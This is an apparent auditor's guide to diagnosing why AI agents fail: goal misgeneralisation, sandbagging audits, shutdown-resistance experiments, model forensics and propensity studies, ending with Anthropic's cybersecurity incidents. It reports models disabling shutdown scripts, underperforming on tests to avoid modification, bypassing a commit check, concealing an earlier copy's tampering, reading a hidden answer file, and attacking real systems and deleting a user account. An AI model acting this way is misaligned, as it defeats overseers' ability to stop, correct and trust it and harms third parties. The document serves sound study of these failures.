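| Right objective, poor search | It looks only five streets ahead and always misses the better route | It uses too few rollouts, and a bad route sometimes looks best |
| Wrong objective | A thorough search finds the dangerous shortcut every time | A limited search finds the dangerous shortcut on half of the runs |

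A planner that uses random rollouts can still fail on every run, as UCT does on the street with tempting exits. These failures count entirely as bias, even though the planner's objective is correct.

The wrong objective in the bottom row can produce variance. In the compute sweep, the agent found the shortcut in half of the runs at a budget between medium and large. If the company counts each of those runs as a failure, error-incoherence is 0.5, even though every failure comes from R. If the company triples the rollouts and the agent takes the shortcut every time, error-incoherence falls to zero while the failure rate doubles. An auditor who watched only error-incoherence might miss the increase in failures.

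Bias can also come from the grader. On the hardest questions in Mehta's study, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were correct, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Because the answer key is the same on every run, its errors look like a persistent fault in the agent. False beliefs, missing knowledge and impossible tasks can also cause errors that repeat across runs.

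The two parts into which Hägele and colleagues divide consistent error add up to the bias:

bias = (average behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

Suppose the company wants deliveries to take 30 minutes, so that the van drives carefully. The training reward is highest at 20 minutes, and the trained agent averages 24. The agent is 4 minutes slower than the reward's optimum, which is 10 minutes faster than the company's target. These deviations partly cancel, leaving an overall bias of 4 − 10 = −6 minutes. Training the agent to fully optimise its reward would increase the squared bias from 36 to 100, for the same reason that a better planner can make a wrong objective more harmful.

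The division helps an auditor decide whether to examine the reward or the agent, but it doesn't isolate planner error. The agent's part also includes any wrong goal the agent learned from a correct reward, as in Ng's test on a trained network.

The Hot Mess results provide limited evidence about objectives. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, since everyone wanted a correct answer or a passing test. Most of the bias they measured therefore probably comes from models failing to know or do something. They expect misspecification to dominate in settings with a poor training objective, because the other errors should shrink as models improve.

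### Why a low share of bias does not mean an agent is safe

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained. The forum post objects that a small share of bias is no comfort if the remaining bias is dangerous, and gives the hypothetical example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Under the pass/fail formula, an agent that behaves perfectly on 999 runs and deletes the customer database on the thousandth has an error-incoherence of 0.999, whether it deleted the database by accident or on purpose.

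The paper's original summary did include the caveat, quoted in the forum post, that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI". In the revised summary, Hägele and colleagues warn that coherent pursuit of badly chosen training goals remains a problem, and they recommend more work on reward hacking and misspecification. Those caveats make the claim about accidents easier to accept for ordinary errors. They don't address an agent that behaves well whenever it is being tested, which, according to the forum post, the paper rules out by assumption. Such an agent makes no errors in the test, so repeating the test produces no errors to split into bias and variance.

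The opposite mistake is to treat all variation as a fault. An agent that alternates between two equally good routes gets the same results each time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* found that agents were more consistent in which tools they used, and in what order (average score 0.87), than in the details they passed to those tools (0.69). An auditor should check whether such differences affect the outcome before trying to remove them.

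### What makes runs differ

When the outcome does vary, the auditor can compare successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task and look for the point where they diverged. In the simulated cockpit of *AeroCopilotBench*, failed runs often left out a required step. For ten of the twelve models, more than half of the omitted steps appeared in at least one of the same model's other two runs. In those cases the model could carry out the step but did not do so reliably.

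Runs of the same task may first differ at one step and begin to fail at another. In Mehta's question-answering tasks, which took about five steps, Llama's runs most often first differed at the second step. Lee studied much longer tasks and compared each run's tools with those used in most of the successful runs by other model families. Successful and failed runs were indistinguishable on this measure for the first half of the task, then gradually diverged. One unusual tool call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too.

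Lee interprets the drift as a cause of failure, and estimates that restarting the third of runs that had drifted most by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 points. The comparison holds the model and the task fixed, but a run that has already hit a problem may turn to unusual tools to recover, which would make the drift a symptom. Restarting could help in either case, so a gain from it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

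Sometimes the variation comes from a compute limit. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the software in car entertainment systems. Its developers ran six scenarios five times each, and the longer ones had less consistent outcomes. But whenever the agent reached a verdict on a scenario, it was the same one. The runs differed mainly because some ran out of steps or retries first. An auditor who recorded those runs as ordinary failures would find high variance and might blame erratic reasoning, when the obvious thing to try is a higher limit.

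During a long run, the agent can also lose track of an instruction that appeared near the beginning. To check for this, the auditor can restate the instruction just before the point where the runs diverge and repeat the task from there. If the failures stop, the agent was able to follow the instruction when it was recent. If they continue at the same rate, forgetting is a less likely cause.

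## Was the agent able to do what was intended?

To learn whether the agent could have done the task, an auditor can restate an instruction that it may have forgotten. A competence check is more general. The auditor lists the skills that the intended behaviour requires, then looks for them in a nearby task or in the same task with a changed incentive. If the agent shows all of them, inability becomes a weaker explanation for the failure.

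Suppose the delivery agent keeps taking the shortcut through the pedestrian area, and an engineer thinks it can't find the safe route. The auditor can test this by leaving every street open and sharply lowering the score for entering the pedestrian area. Closing the shortcut instead would leave fewer routes to search, so finding the safe route would be weak evidence about the original problem. If the agent takes the safe route after the score change, with the same compute budget, it was able to find and drive that route all along. A failed check is harder to interpret, because the agent may be unable to drive the safe route or may score it low for some other reason.

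### The coin experiments

The coin-collecting agent mentioned earlier comes from experiments on small networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the far right, against a wall.

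The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still ran and jumped well, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Agents from ten training runs with different random seeds all behaved this way.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong goal, from capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

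They also trained agents with the coin in a random place on some of the levels. An earlier version of the work, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), gives the shares as 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11%. Randomising just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past the coin to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. So the same kind of network could learn to fetch a coin from anywhere. But these were newly trained agents, so their success doesn't prove that the original agents already had every skill they needed.

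"It wants to reach the end" is also only an approximate description of the original agents. An agent that ignored the coin would still run into it sometimes, and the researchers measured how often by making the coin invisible. The original agents, which had never seen a moved coin in training, got the coin more often than this baseline, so it had some influence on them.

In another test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to separate two goals that fit the agent's behaviour: moving right and reaching the wall. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which favours "move right". However, the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin hardly changed them. If an auditor used the critic's estimates as R, stopping at the wall would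 score higher than what the agent did, and Ng's Optimization Verification test would indicate a search error. The auditor would find no error if they instead inferred R from the agent's movements.

A low score on the intended goal does not by itself show that an agent is competently pursuing another goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also scores its agents on the suspected unintended goal, which it never uses in training. In one of its games, a mouse must collect keys to open chests. No test level has more than three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys is probably overvaluing keys. The key counts supported the view that the mouse was still capable but pursuing the wrong goal. An auditor should choose the suspected goal before looking at the runs, since anyone who tries enough goals will find one that fits.

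### Where capability and goal blur

One objection is that a learned policy may not have separate parts for "capability" and "goal". Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might not recognise the coin in a new position. The failure would then begin with perception, which most people would call a skill. Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour, so they don't have to assume that the network contains one.

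Competence and choice of target also overlap in planning agents that set their own targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent needs to understand its own abilities to judge whether it can reach a target. Improving that judgement makes the agent more competent and less likely to choose a bad target.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than wander at random, so its behaviour can't reveal what it wants. If there is cheese and the mouse goes to it, the mouse may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry.

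These are good reasons not to treat an agent's goal as a single hidden fact, but an auditor only needs to distinguish between explanations that call for different fixes. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position during training helped regardless of whether the network had failed to recognise the coin or had learned not to value it. Teaching it to jump better would not have helped in either case.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal way to tell goal-seeking from incompetence. It compares two explanations of an agent's path:

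- **An agent with a goal.** For each possible goal, calculate how likely something heading there, with occasional random moves, would be to take this path. Then average over the goals.
- **A device without a goal.** Do the same for fixed rules that link whatever is directly ahead to a move.

The method was tested on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It assigned a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's former location came from an agent with a goal. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 7%. The method needs a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. It could also mistake a consistent planning error, such as UCT's tendency to turn off at the first exit, for a goal.

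### Comparing performance with measured ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned the competence check into a number. They measured how well a model did on small subtasks, predicted how well it should then do on a larger task, and compared the prediction with its actual performance:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

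A score of 1 means that the model used all of its measured ability, and 0 means that it did no better than choosing at random. A model that does as well as its ability allows can score 1 even if it does the task badly.

The tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. When a model had to measure a block, each measurement had a typical error of 10%, but the model could measure the block again.

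| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and execute | Choose such an arrangement and build it despite random disturbances | The same three, plus building |
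| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

For information gathering, the researchers asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors like these to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

For example, with five blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest have a combined height of 17.5 cm. If a model is expected to build a 17.2 cm tower given its errors, but builds one of 16.1 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.1 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or 0.5. Only 0.3 cm of the 1.4 cm it lost comes from limited ability.

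Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of their measured ability on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and then built a worse tower. The greater length of the larger tasks did not explain the drop.

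Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers only a little, and they stayed well below what its ability predicted. Telling it that the answer didn't matter made the towers worse.

All eight models are out of date, so the method matters more than the scores. A low score shows that a model left some of its ability unused, but not why. The model may not have seen how the subtasks fit together, which would be a planning error. The logs make this less likely, since models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the tasks they needed prompting to look beyond their first idea. Training may also have taught them to keep their output short or finish quickly. In that case, accuracy has less weight in the model's objective R than in the user's objective U.

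Arghal and colleagues have since used simpler competence checks on the grid-navigating model that sometimes picked up a useless key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so inability is a poor explanation for its detours to the key. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs, whereas a model with no preference for keys should take that path about half the time.

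They also rotated and mirrored the grids and swapped the start with the goal, which changes the layout but not the difficulty. Performance did not change significantly. If it had, that would have suggested a bias towards particular layouts rather than a general lack of ability.

### Deliberate underperformance

Measuring ability through subtasks works only if the agent tries on the subtasks. An agent that underperforms on them too will have a low predicted score, and may look fully goal-directed when it does equally badly on the larger task. Concealing ability in this way, which researchers call "sandbagging", makes a wrong objective look like a weak planner. As with the coin-collecting agent, Ng's test will point to a search error if the auditor uses the official score as R.

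Elicitation means trying to bring out an agent's full ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested how well elicitation exposes underperformance. One team prepared five language models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A second team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were.

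In the first phase, the investigators could read transcripts, change prompts and train probes on the models' internal activity. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperforming model and accusing all three honest ones. Changing the prompt was especially misleading, because one underperforming model improved less than some honest models did.

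In the second phase, the investigators could also train the models, and they got two out of five right. Their best method was to train a model on a stronger model's correct solution to a single test question. This brought out the full ability of both underperforming models on the tests where they had held back. The investigators caught only one of the two during the game, because they ran out of time to apply the method to tasks involving tools.

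The method was better at removing underperformance than at proving it. One honest model improved by 10 percentage points on a set of science questions, and the investigators continued to suspect it. In noughts and crosses, most models reached almost 100% after training, but this was new learning rather than hidden ability, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves it had just seen. The gain can also overstate how much ability a model was hiding. One underperforming model gained about 35 points, although it had been hiding only 13.

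In noise injection, the auditor makes small random changes to a network's weights and retests it. This usually makes an honest model worse, but it can improve an underperforming one if the noise disrupts whatever is keeping its performance down. After the game, Taylor and colleagues divided each model's best accuracy at several noise levels by its accuracy without noise. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where models underperformed and 1.04 where they did not. The difference was statistically significant, but too small and inconsistent to show whether a particular model was underperforming. The ratio can also exceed 1 by chance, because it uses the best of several results. Models that had merely been told to do badly had improved much more, typically doubling their accuracy.

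Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning could fail to bring out ability that a model was holding back. Training on good examples quickly recovered that ability, and adding noise to a model's weights could reveal that it was holding back.

In both studies, researchers had deliberately trained the models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning might resist elicitation more strongly. Their two underperforming models also came from the same base model, so the results may not carry over to other models.

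If a model improves after training on one demonstration, that is evidence against a fixed limit on its ability, but it doesn't show whether the model was holding back, needed a better prompt, or learned something from the demonstration. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to developers because it can remove underperformance even when nobody knows the cause. An auditor who needs to know the cause should keep a copy of the model from before the training, which may remove the behaviour under investigation.

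## How do auditors test competing explanations of a language-model agent's behaviour?

A language-model agent has no separate planner to upgrade and no objective to read, so auditors usually have to test explanations of its behaviour by changing its situation. They write down the competing explanations and find a feature of the situation that should affect the agent's behaviour differently depending on which explanation is right. They then do a counterfactual rerun, which means running the agent again from the same point with only that feature changed.

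Suppose the delivery company uses a language model to choose which messages its manager should read, and the model leaves out one that recommends replacing the model. The model may have missed the message in a crowded inbox, which would be a failure of ability. It may have interpreted the ambiguous instruction "urgent messages only" as excluding the message. Or its objective may favour staying in use. To test these explanations, the auditor can shorten the inbox, define "urgent", or edit the message so that it recommends replacing some other program. If the model includes the message only after the last change, the third explanation becomes much more likely.

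### What a changed rate shows

Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, the auditor has to compare rates. If the message goes missing in 12 of 20 runs before an edit and 8 of 20 after it, the difference could easily be chance. The same percentages over 200 runs each would be very unlikely to be chance.

A change in how often a behaviour occurs is often more informative than the rate itself. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, point out that researchers who report shutdown resistance have usually designed a setup to produce it. A high rate could mean that the model tends to protect itself, or only that the right setup can get a model to do almost anything. The auditor can help separate these explanations by removing the threat of shutdown and keeping everything else the same. A low rate may mean that the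 model cares little about being shut down, or just that it is reluctant to interfere with any process that people have set up. Here the auditor can compare how often the model interferes when that would change the outcome and when it would not.

A changed rate shows that the edit made a difference, but not why. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the same study, gives the example of a model that deletes more messages when its goals conflict with those of the people it works for. The model may be deleting them to advance its own goals, or the conflict may only have drawn its attention to the option. Edits also tend to change more than the auditor intended. For example, a message about replacing some other program may seem more urgent to the manager's assistant for reasons unrelated to its own survival.

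### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems, which they fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, Palisade warned each model that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which it could do by disabling the shutdown script. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88–95% of runs.

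At least three explanations fit that result, and they predict different responses to three edits:

| Explanation | Shutdown clearly takes priority | Shutdown comes after the task | Shutdown is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't tell which instruction comes first | Stops resisting | Stops resisting | Little change |
| Its objective favours finishing the task | May go on resisting | Stops resisting | Little change |
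| Its objective favours its own survival | May go on resisting | Goes on resisting | Resists more |

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried all three edits on a similar task, running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the command that would shut it down.

| Version | Runs that complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
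| Told in advance to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and to comply by running the command | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Under the strict measure, Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but it didn't sabotage the shutdown in all the others. It often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, which the measure also counts as non-compliance. Thorstad notes that the clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in all three models the team tested. The result in the last row is the hardest to reconcile with a strong drive to survive, because a model with that drive should also object to shutdown once the task is over.

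The third version set the priority and also told the model how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change. In a third of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, Gemini also wondered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, which suggests another source of confusion.

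Palisade's clearer instructions did not work on every model. According to Thorstad, an instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When Palisade added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4's resistance was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when Palisade said that the instruction took priority over all others. In earlier Palisade experiments, codex-mini, a small OpenAI coding model, prevented shutdown in 47% of runs despite an instruction that covered unfinished tasks. Those figures are hard to explain by a missing statement of priorities, but they could reflect either poor instruction-following or a settled objective. Thorstad stresses that most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen, on a single task.

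The evidence that models resist shutdown to preserve themselves is mixed. When Palisade told models that they would never run again, every model it tested resisted shutdown more, though the warning was so unrealistic that the models may have treated it as fiction. In the DeepMind experiment, the threat of replacement had no visible effect on a model that had already been told shutdown took priority. Both results could occur if models mildly prefer to keep running but a clear instruction overrides that preference. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that results like Palisade's do not yet distinguish self-preservation from ambiguous instructions or an incentive to finish the task. They accept that the behaviour occurred, but say that a claim about its cause requires control experiments that rule out simpler explanations.

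Some critics object that ambiguity doesn't make the behaviour harmless. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish a quiz has treated staying on as useful for its task, and staying on is useful for almost any task. If the model puts its task above people's ability to stop it, its objective is wrong, whether or not it also has survival as a goal. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task can't rule this out, because a model that only protects its task would also comply once the task was finished.

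The two sides disagree mainly about whether instructions can fix the fault. The DeepMind researchers worry less about a goal that comes from the prompt than about one that a model carries between situations, because people can rewrite a prompt. The critics doubt that anyone can list in advance every harmful action that might help with a task. An auditor could test this by giving the model a general rule, such as "people's ability to stop you comes before any task", and then giving it chances to interfere with that ability in ways the rule doesn't name. If the model follows the rule only when someone mentions shutdown explicitly, rewording the prompt is a poor fix.

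### Model forensics

In the shutdown dispute, researchers observed a behaviour and then looked for its cause. In 2026 a group of researchers, two of whom had worked on the DeepMind experiment, turned this kind of investigation into a general procedure. They first called it model incrimination and later model forensics, which is a better name because the investigation may clear the model. The main question is whether the model knew it was going against the user's wishes. Anthropic asks a similar question about harmful compliance, which is whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and carried on.

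*Model Incrimination* describes six environments in which models do something concerning, and a two-step protocol for investigating why. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to collect possible explanations. Because the chain of thought can be misleading, they then test those explanations by changing the environment and by other methods. Nobody knows the true cause in these environments, so investigators look for agreement between independent experiments.

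In one case, the user asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to add an automatic check to a software library and commit the change. The check found many errors already in the library and blocked the model's own commit. In 13% of runs the model found a way around the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning included remarks about how much work the fixes would be.

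If the model was avoiding effort, it should have taken fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had believed that the errors should stay, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when asked about the situation as an outsider, and it never did. *Model Incrimination* concludes that the model has a real disposition towards less effortful actions. The first result alone would also fit a model that doubted it could fix many errors, so the conclusion also depends on the other evidence.

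It was harder to find out whether the model knew the user would disapprove of its shortcuts. The investigators let it choose how widely a reviewer would check its work. If it knew, they expected it to choose a narrow review after taking a shortcut. It chose a narrow review no more often after shortcuts than after honest runs. But it may have misunderstood the choice, suspected a test, or been willing to take shortcuts but not to hide them. The investigators therefore treat the result as weak evidence that the model did not know the user would disapprove.

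Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz, who led the work, describe an earlier investigation in which DeepSeek R1 took a simple arithmetic test. R1 first read a document which said that any model scoring above 50% would lose its arithmetic skills and not be deployed. It then scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. The prompt also said that the aim was to see whether the model could be deployed, and R1's reasoning suggested that it often took this as a request for a low score. Without that evidence, the low scores would look like deliberate underperformance to avoid being changed.

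The investigators tried two sets of edits that removed this confusion without telling R1 to do well. Both dropped the sentence about deployment and lengthened the document. One also labelled the consequences as information for developers only. The other moved them into a record of changes, with a note that they still applied but that the model was not supposed to see them. R1's rate of underperformance fell to 6.5% and 4.2%. A model trying to escape the consequences would have had just as much reason to underperform after the edits, so confusion better explains R1's behaviour.

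The same edits reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero. Singh and Kroiz were less confident about this result because they could not read o3's full reasoning, but they still wrote that confusion fully explained the behaviour of both models. A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disagreed and produced results from a wider set of prompts. Even without the sentence about deployment, o3 underperformed under many of these prompts when a high score would make it lose its deployment or its skills, but not when a high score had unrelated consequences. The forensics researchers accepted that these results answered their objection to the earlier study and said they regretted the stronger wording.

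Removing a behaviour with an edit is therefore weak evidence about its cause when other edits could also have removed it. Singh and Kroiz developed their edits on R1 and applied them to o3 unchanged, so they had not searched for an edit that worked on o3. But they varied only how confusing the situation was, while the critic varied what the model stood to lose. An auditor needs both kinds of edit, and should be cautious about applying a finding about one model to another.

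### Causes that hide behind other causes

Another of these investigations found a motive that nobody had proposed in advance. R1 took a test and then had to report anything suspicious. Its files included a note in which what appeared to be an earlier copy of R1 said it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. The rate dropped to 7.4% when the note described the same tampering by a human whistleblower, while other models showed at most a twofold drop.

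If R1 had acted only out of concern about weapons, the source of the tampering should have mattered much less. Its reasoning also mentioned being the same model as the earlier copy and needing to be consistent with it. The investigators checked whether R1 trusted its own notes more, but it expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), so trust was not the explanation. When the copy had tampered just for fun, R1 concealed it in only one of 86 runs, which shows that it understood what it was supposed to report. Its loyalty to the earlier copy was fragile, since removing the line "I hope you understand why I did this" from the note greatly reduced the concealment.

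Testing one feature at a time can miss a real cause. In a third investigation, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. It found a document showing that the company's main customer used its drones to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and it warned the investors in 65% of runs. Replacing the ethically troubling content reduced that rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single edit.

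Moving the company's customer from Myanmar to Sweden seemed to make little difference, as the model still warned investors 59% of the time. But after the investigators removed several other reasons for a warning, including signs that the email misled its readers, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%. The country did matter, but there were so many other reasons for a warning that removing this one rarely changed the model's decision, and an auditor who tested each feature alone would have dismissed it.

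The recipient also affected how often the model gave a warning. With the same document, it did so in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A general wish to expose wrongdoing would lead to high rates for the reporter and the regulator. The pattern fits better with a concern for people about to make a financial decision without the facts.

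### Designing a fair test

Since a confusing environment can produce alarming behaviour from a harmless model, Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh drew up five rules after building more than 20 of them:

1. **Uncertain causes.** Several explanations should be plausible at the start. If reading a few transcripts settles the matter, the environment is poor practice for harder cases.
2. **Surprising behaviour.** The behaviour should not be an obvious result of training. A model trained to be honest gives investigators little to explain when it tells the truth.
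3. **Clear user intent.** If stating the priorities more clearly removes the behaviour, ambiguity probably caused it.
4. **No hidden nudges.** The environment shouldn't supply both a bad action and a reason for taking it, as a note from an earlier copy of the model can.
5. **Realism.** A reasonable person should be able to imagine the situation arising in real use.

The rules are hard to satisfy together. The funding email is realistic and doesn't suggest what the model should do, but a warning from an ethically trained model isn't very surprising. In another environment, a model had to guess a secret number using hints that were wrong 30% of the time, and the program giving the hints revealed which file held the number. Kimi K2 Thinking read the file in 76.8% of runs. This was more surprising, but no competent tester would leave the answer there, so the model may have thought that finding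 it was the real puzzle. Kroiz and Singh say that current models rarely misbehave in the ways they want to study unless the environment is somewhat contrived.

An auditor of a real incident can't choose the environment, but can still use the third and fourth rules to identify two things to look for in the original prompt and files before attributing anything to the objective. Counterfactual reruns, like plain repeats, have to start from the original conditions, so they are possible only if someone saved the conversation and files at the time.

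### Propensity inference

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for causes that operate across many situations, whereas forensics investigates one incident in depth. They built 11 environments in which a model could take an action that people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message or failing to escalate a security incident. They then varied 12 factors in 628,653 runs of 23 models.

Six of the factors were "strategic", meaning they changed what the model might gain by misbehaving. These included a stated goal, a conflict between the model and the people around it, a threat of replacement, and human oversight. The other six were "non-strategic" and included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and an instruction to avoid actions that humans would not want. The researchers set each factor at random, independently of the others, so that they could estimate its separate effect.

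They measured effects by the odds of misbehaviour, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling the odds takes a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 5% is much larger than one from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each group improved a statistical model's predictions. If S is the improvement from the strategic factors alone, N from the non-strategic ones alone, and T from all twelve, then

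strategic share = (S − N + T) / 2T

With improvements of 60, 50 and 100, for example, the share would be 55%. The share was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data, and showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

UK AISI warns that the strategic share depends on which factors the researchers included. If they had left out the instruction to avoid unwanted actions, one of the most influential non-strategic factors, the strategic share would probably have been higher, even with the same models. A share of 50% therefore does not mean that half of a model's misbehaviour comes from a wrong objective.

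A stated goal or a conflict increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. Whether the action would work made little difference. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that the models were carefully pursuing results, though some of the edits were subtle and the models may have missed them. Irrelevant material, which should matter if a model is overlooking things, increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's.

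Even a large and consistent effect can have an innocent cause. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models reacted especially strongly to conflict in an environment where a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. They almost always sent the email when there was no conflict, but when there was one they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as misbehaviour because the matter was urgent. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may have been reasonable caution. They avoid calling such actions "misaligned" and say that their results are not direct evidence about the models' decision-making. UK AISI's summary goes further and describes the results as supporting the view that earlier alarming cases partly reflected genuine misalignment.

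The researchers also had to account for a selection effect. The first versions of their environments typically produced no misbehaviour, so they had to adjust them until some appeared. Suppose someone writes 50 versions of a prompt that threatens the model, each with a true misbehaviour rate of 5%, and runs each one 20 times. The version with the most misbehaviour will probably show three or four incidents by luck, a rate of 15–20%. If the tester then removes the threat and reruns that version, the rate will tend to fall back to 5%, and the threat will seem to have caused the difference.

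To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues used random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models when making their adjustments, so that the adjustments did not favour the versions with a threat. An auditor can avoid the problem more simply by finalising the prompt and then collecting new runs with and without the threat. Neither precaution makes the environments typical of ordinary use, and some models' reasoning included the suspicion that they were being tested.

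Newer models also differ in what triggers their misbehaviour. *AM-Bench* (2026) switched a threat and an opportunity to misbehave on and off for ten frontier models. Misbehaviour was usually most common when both were present, but for GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano the opportunity alone had at least as much effect. No two models had the same pattern of weaknesses, so an auditor has to run the edits on the model that caused the incident.

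## Can the transcript be trusted to name the cause?

A language-model agent's transcript records what the agent did, what its tools returned and, usually, the reasoning it wrote before each action. An auditor may be too quick to accept that reasoning when it seems to explain a failure. Anthropic accepted such an explanation in July 2026, after some of its Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests, but changed its mind about six weeks later.

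### The incidents and the first explanation

The models were doing security exercises that required finding a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software to the public and entered a real company's database. An unreleased research model of similar ability broke into an unrelated third party's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted a user account.

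The July report called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning regularly described the internet as part of the simulation. On this account, the models had a false belief, and the faulty test setup was to blame. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* defines the root cause as the first departure from a correct run. An automated judge using that definition might well have blamed the setup too, since the configuration error came before anything the models did.

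On 9 September Anthropic published a fuller investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which it says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The company now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

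The September assessment also describes a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running. Anthropic has not studied this incident as closely as the others.

### What each method could show

The investigators began by reading the models' reasoning. Mythos 5 noticed a website's defences against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It then wrote that its planned attack would not be acceptable on the real internet, decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, and continued. This could be an honest mistake or an excuse. We can't tell which from the reasoning, because models don't write down everything that affects their actions.

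The investigators cut the transcript off at various points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might be affecting the real world. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model released the software, although the evidence that the internet was real had kept growing. The rate also changed when the test software condensed the model's history into a summary, falling to near zero after one summary and jumping to about 40% after another.

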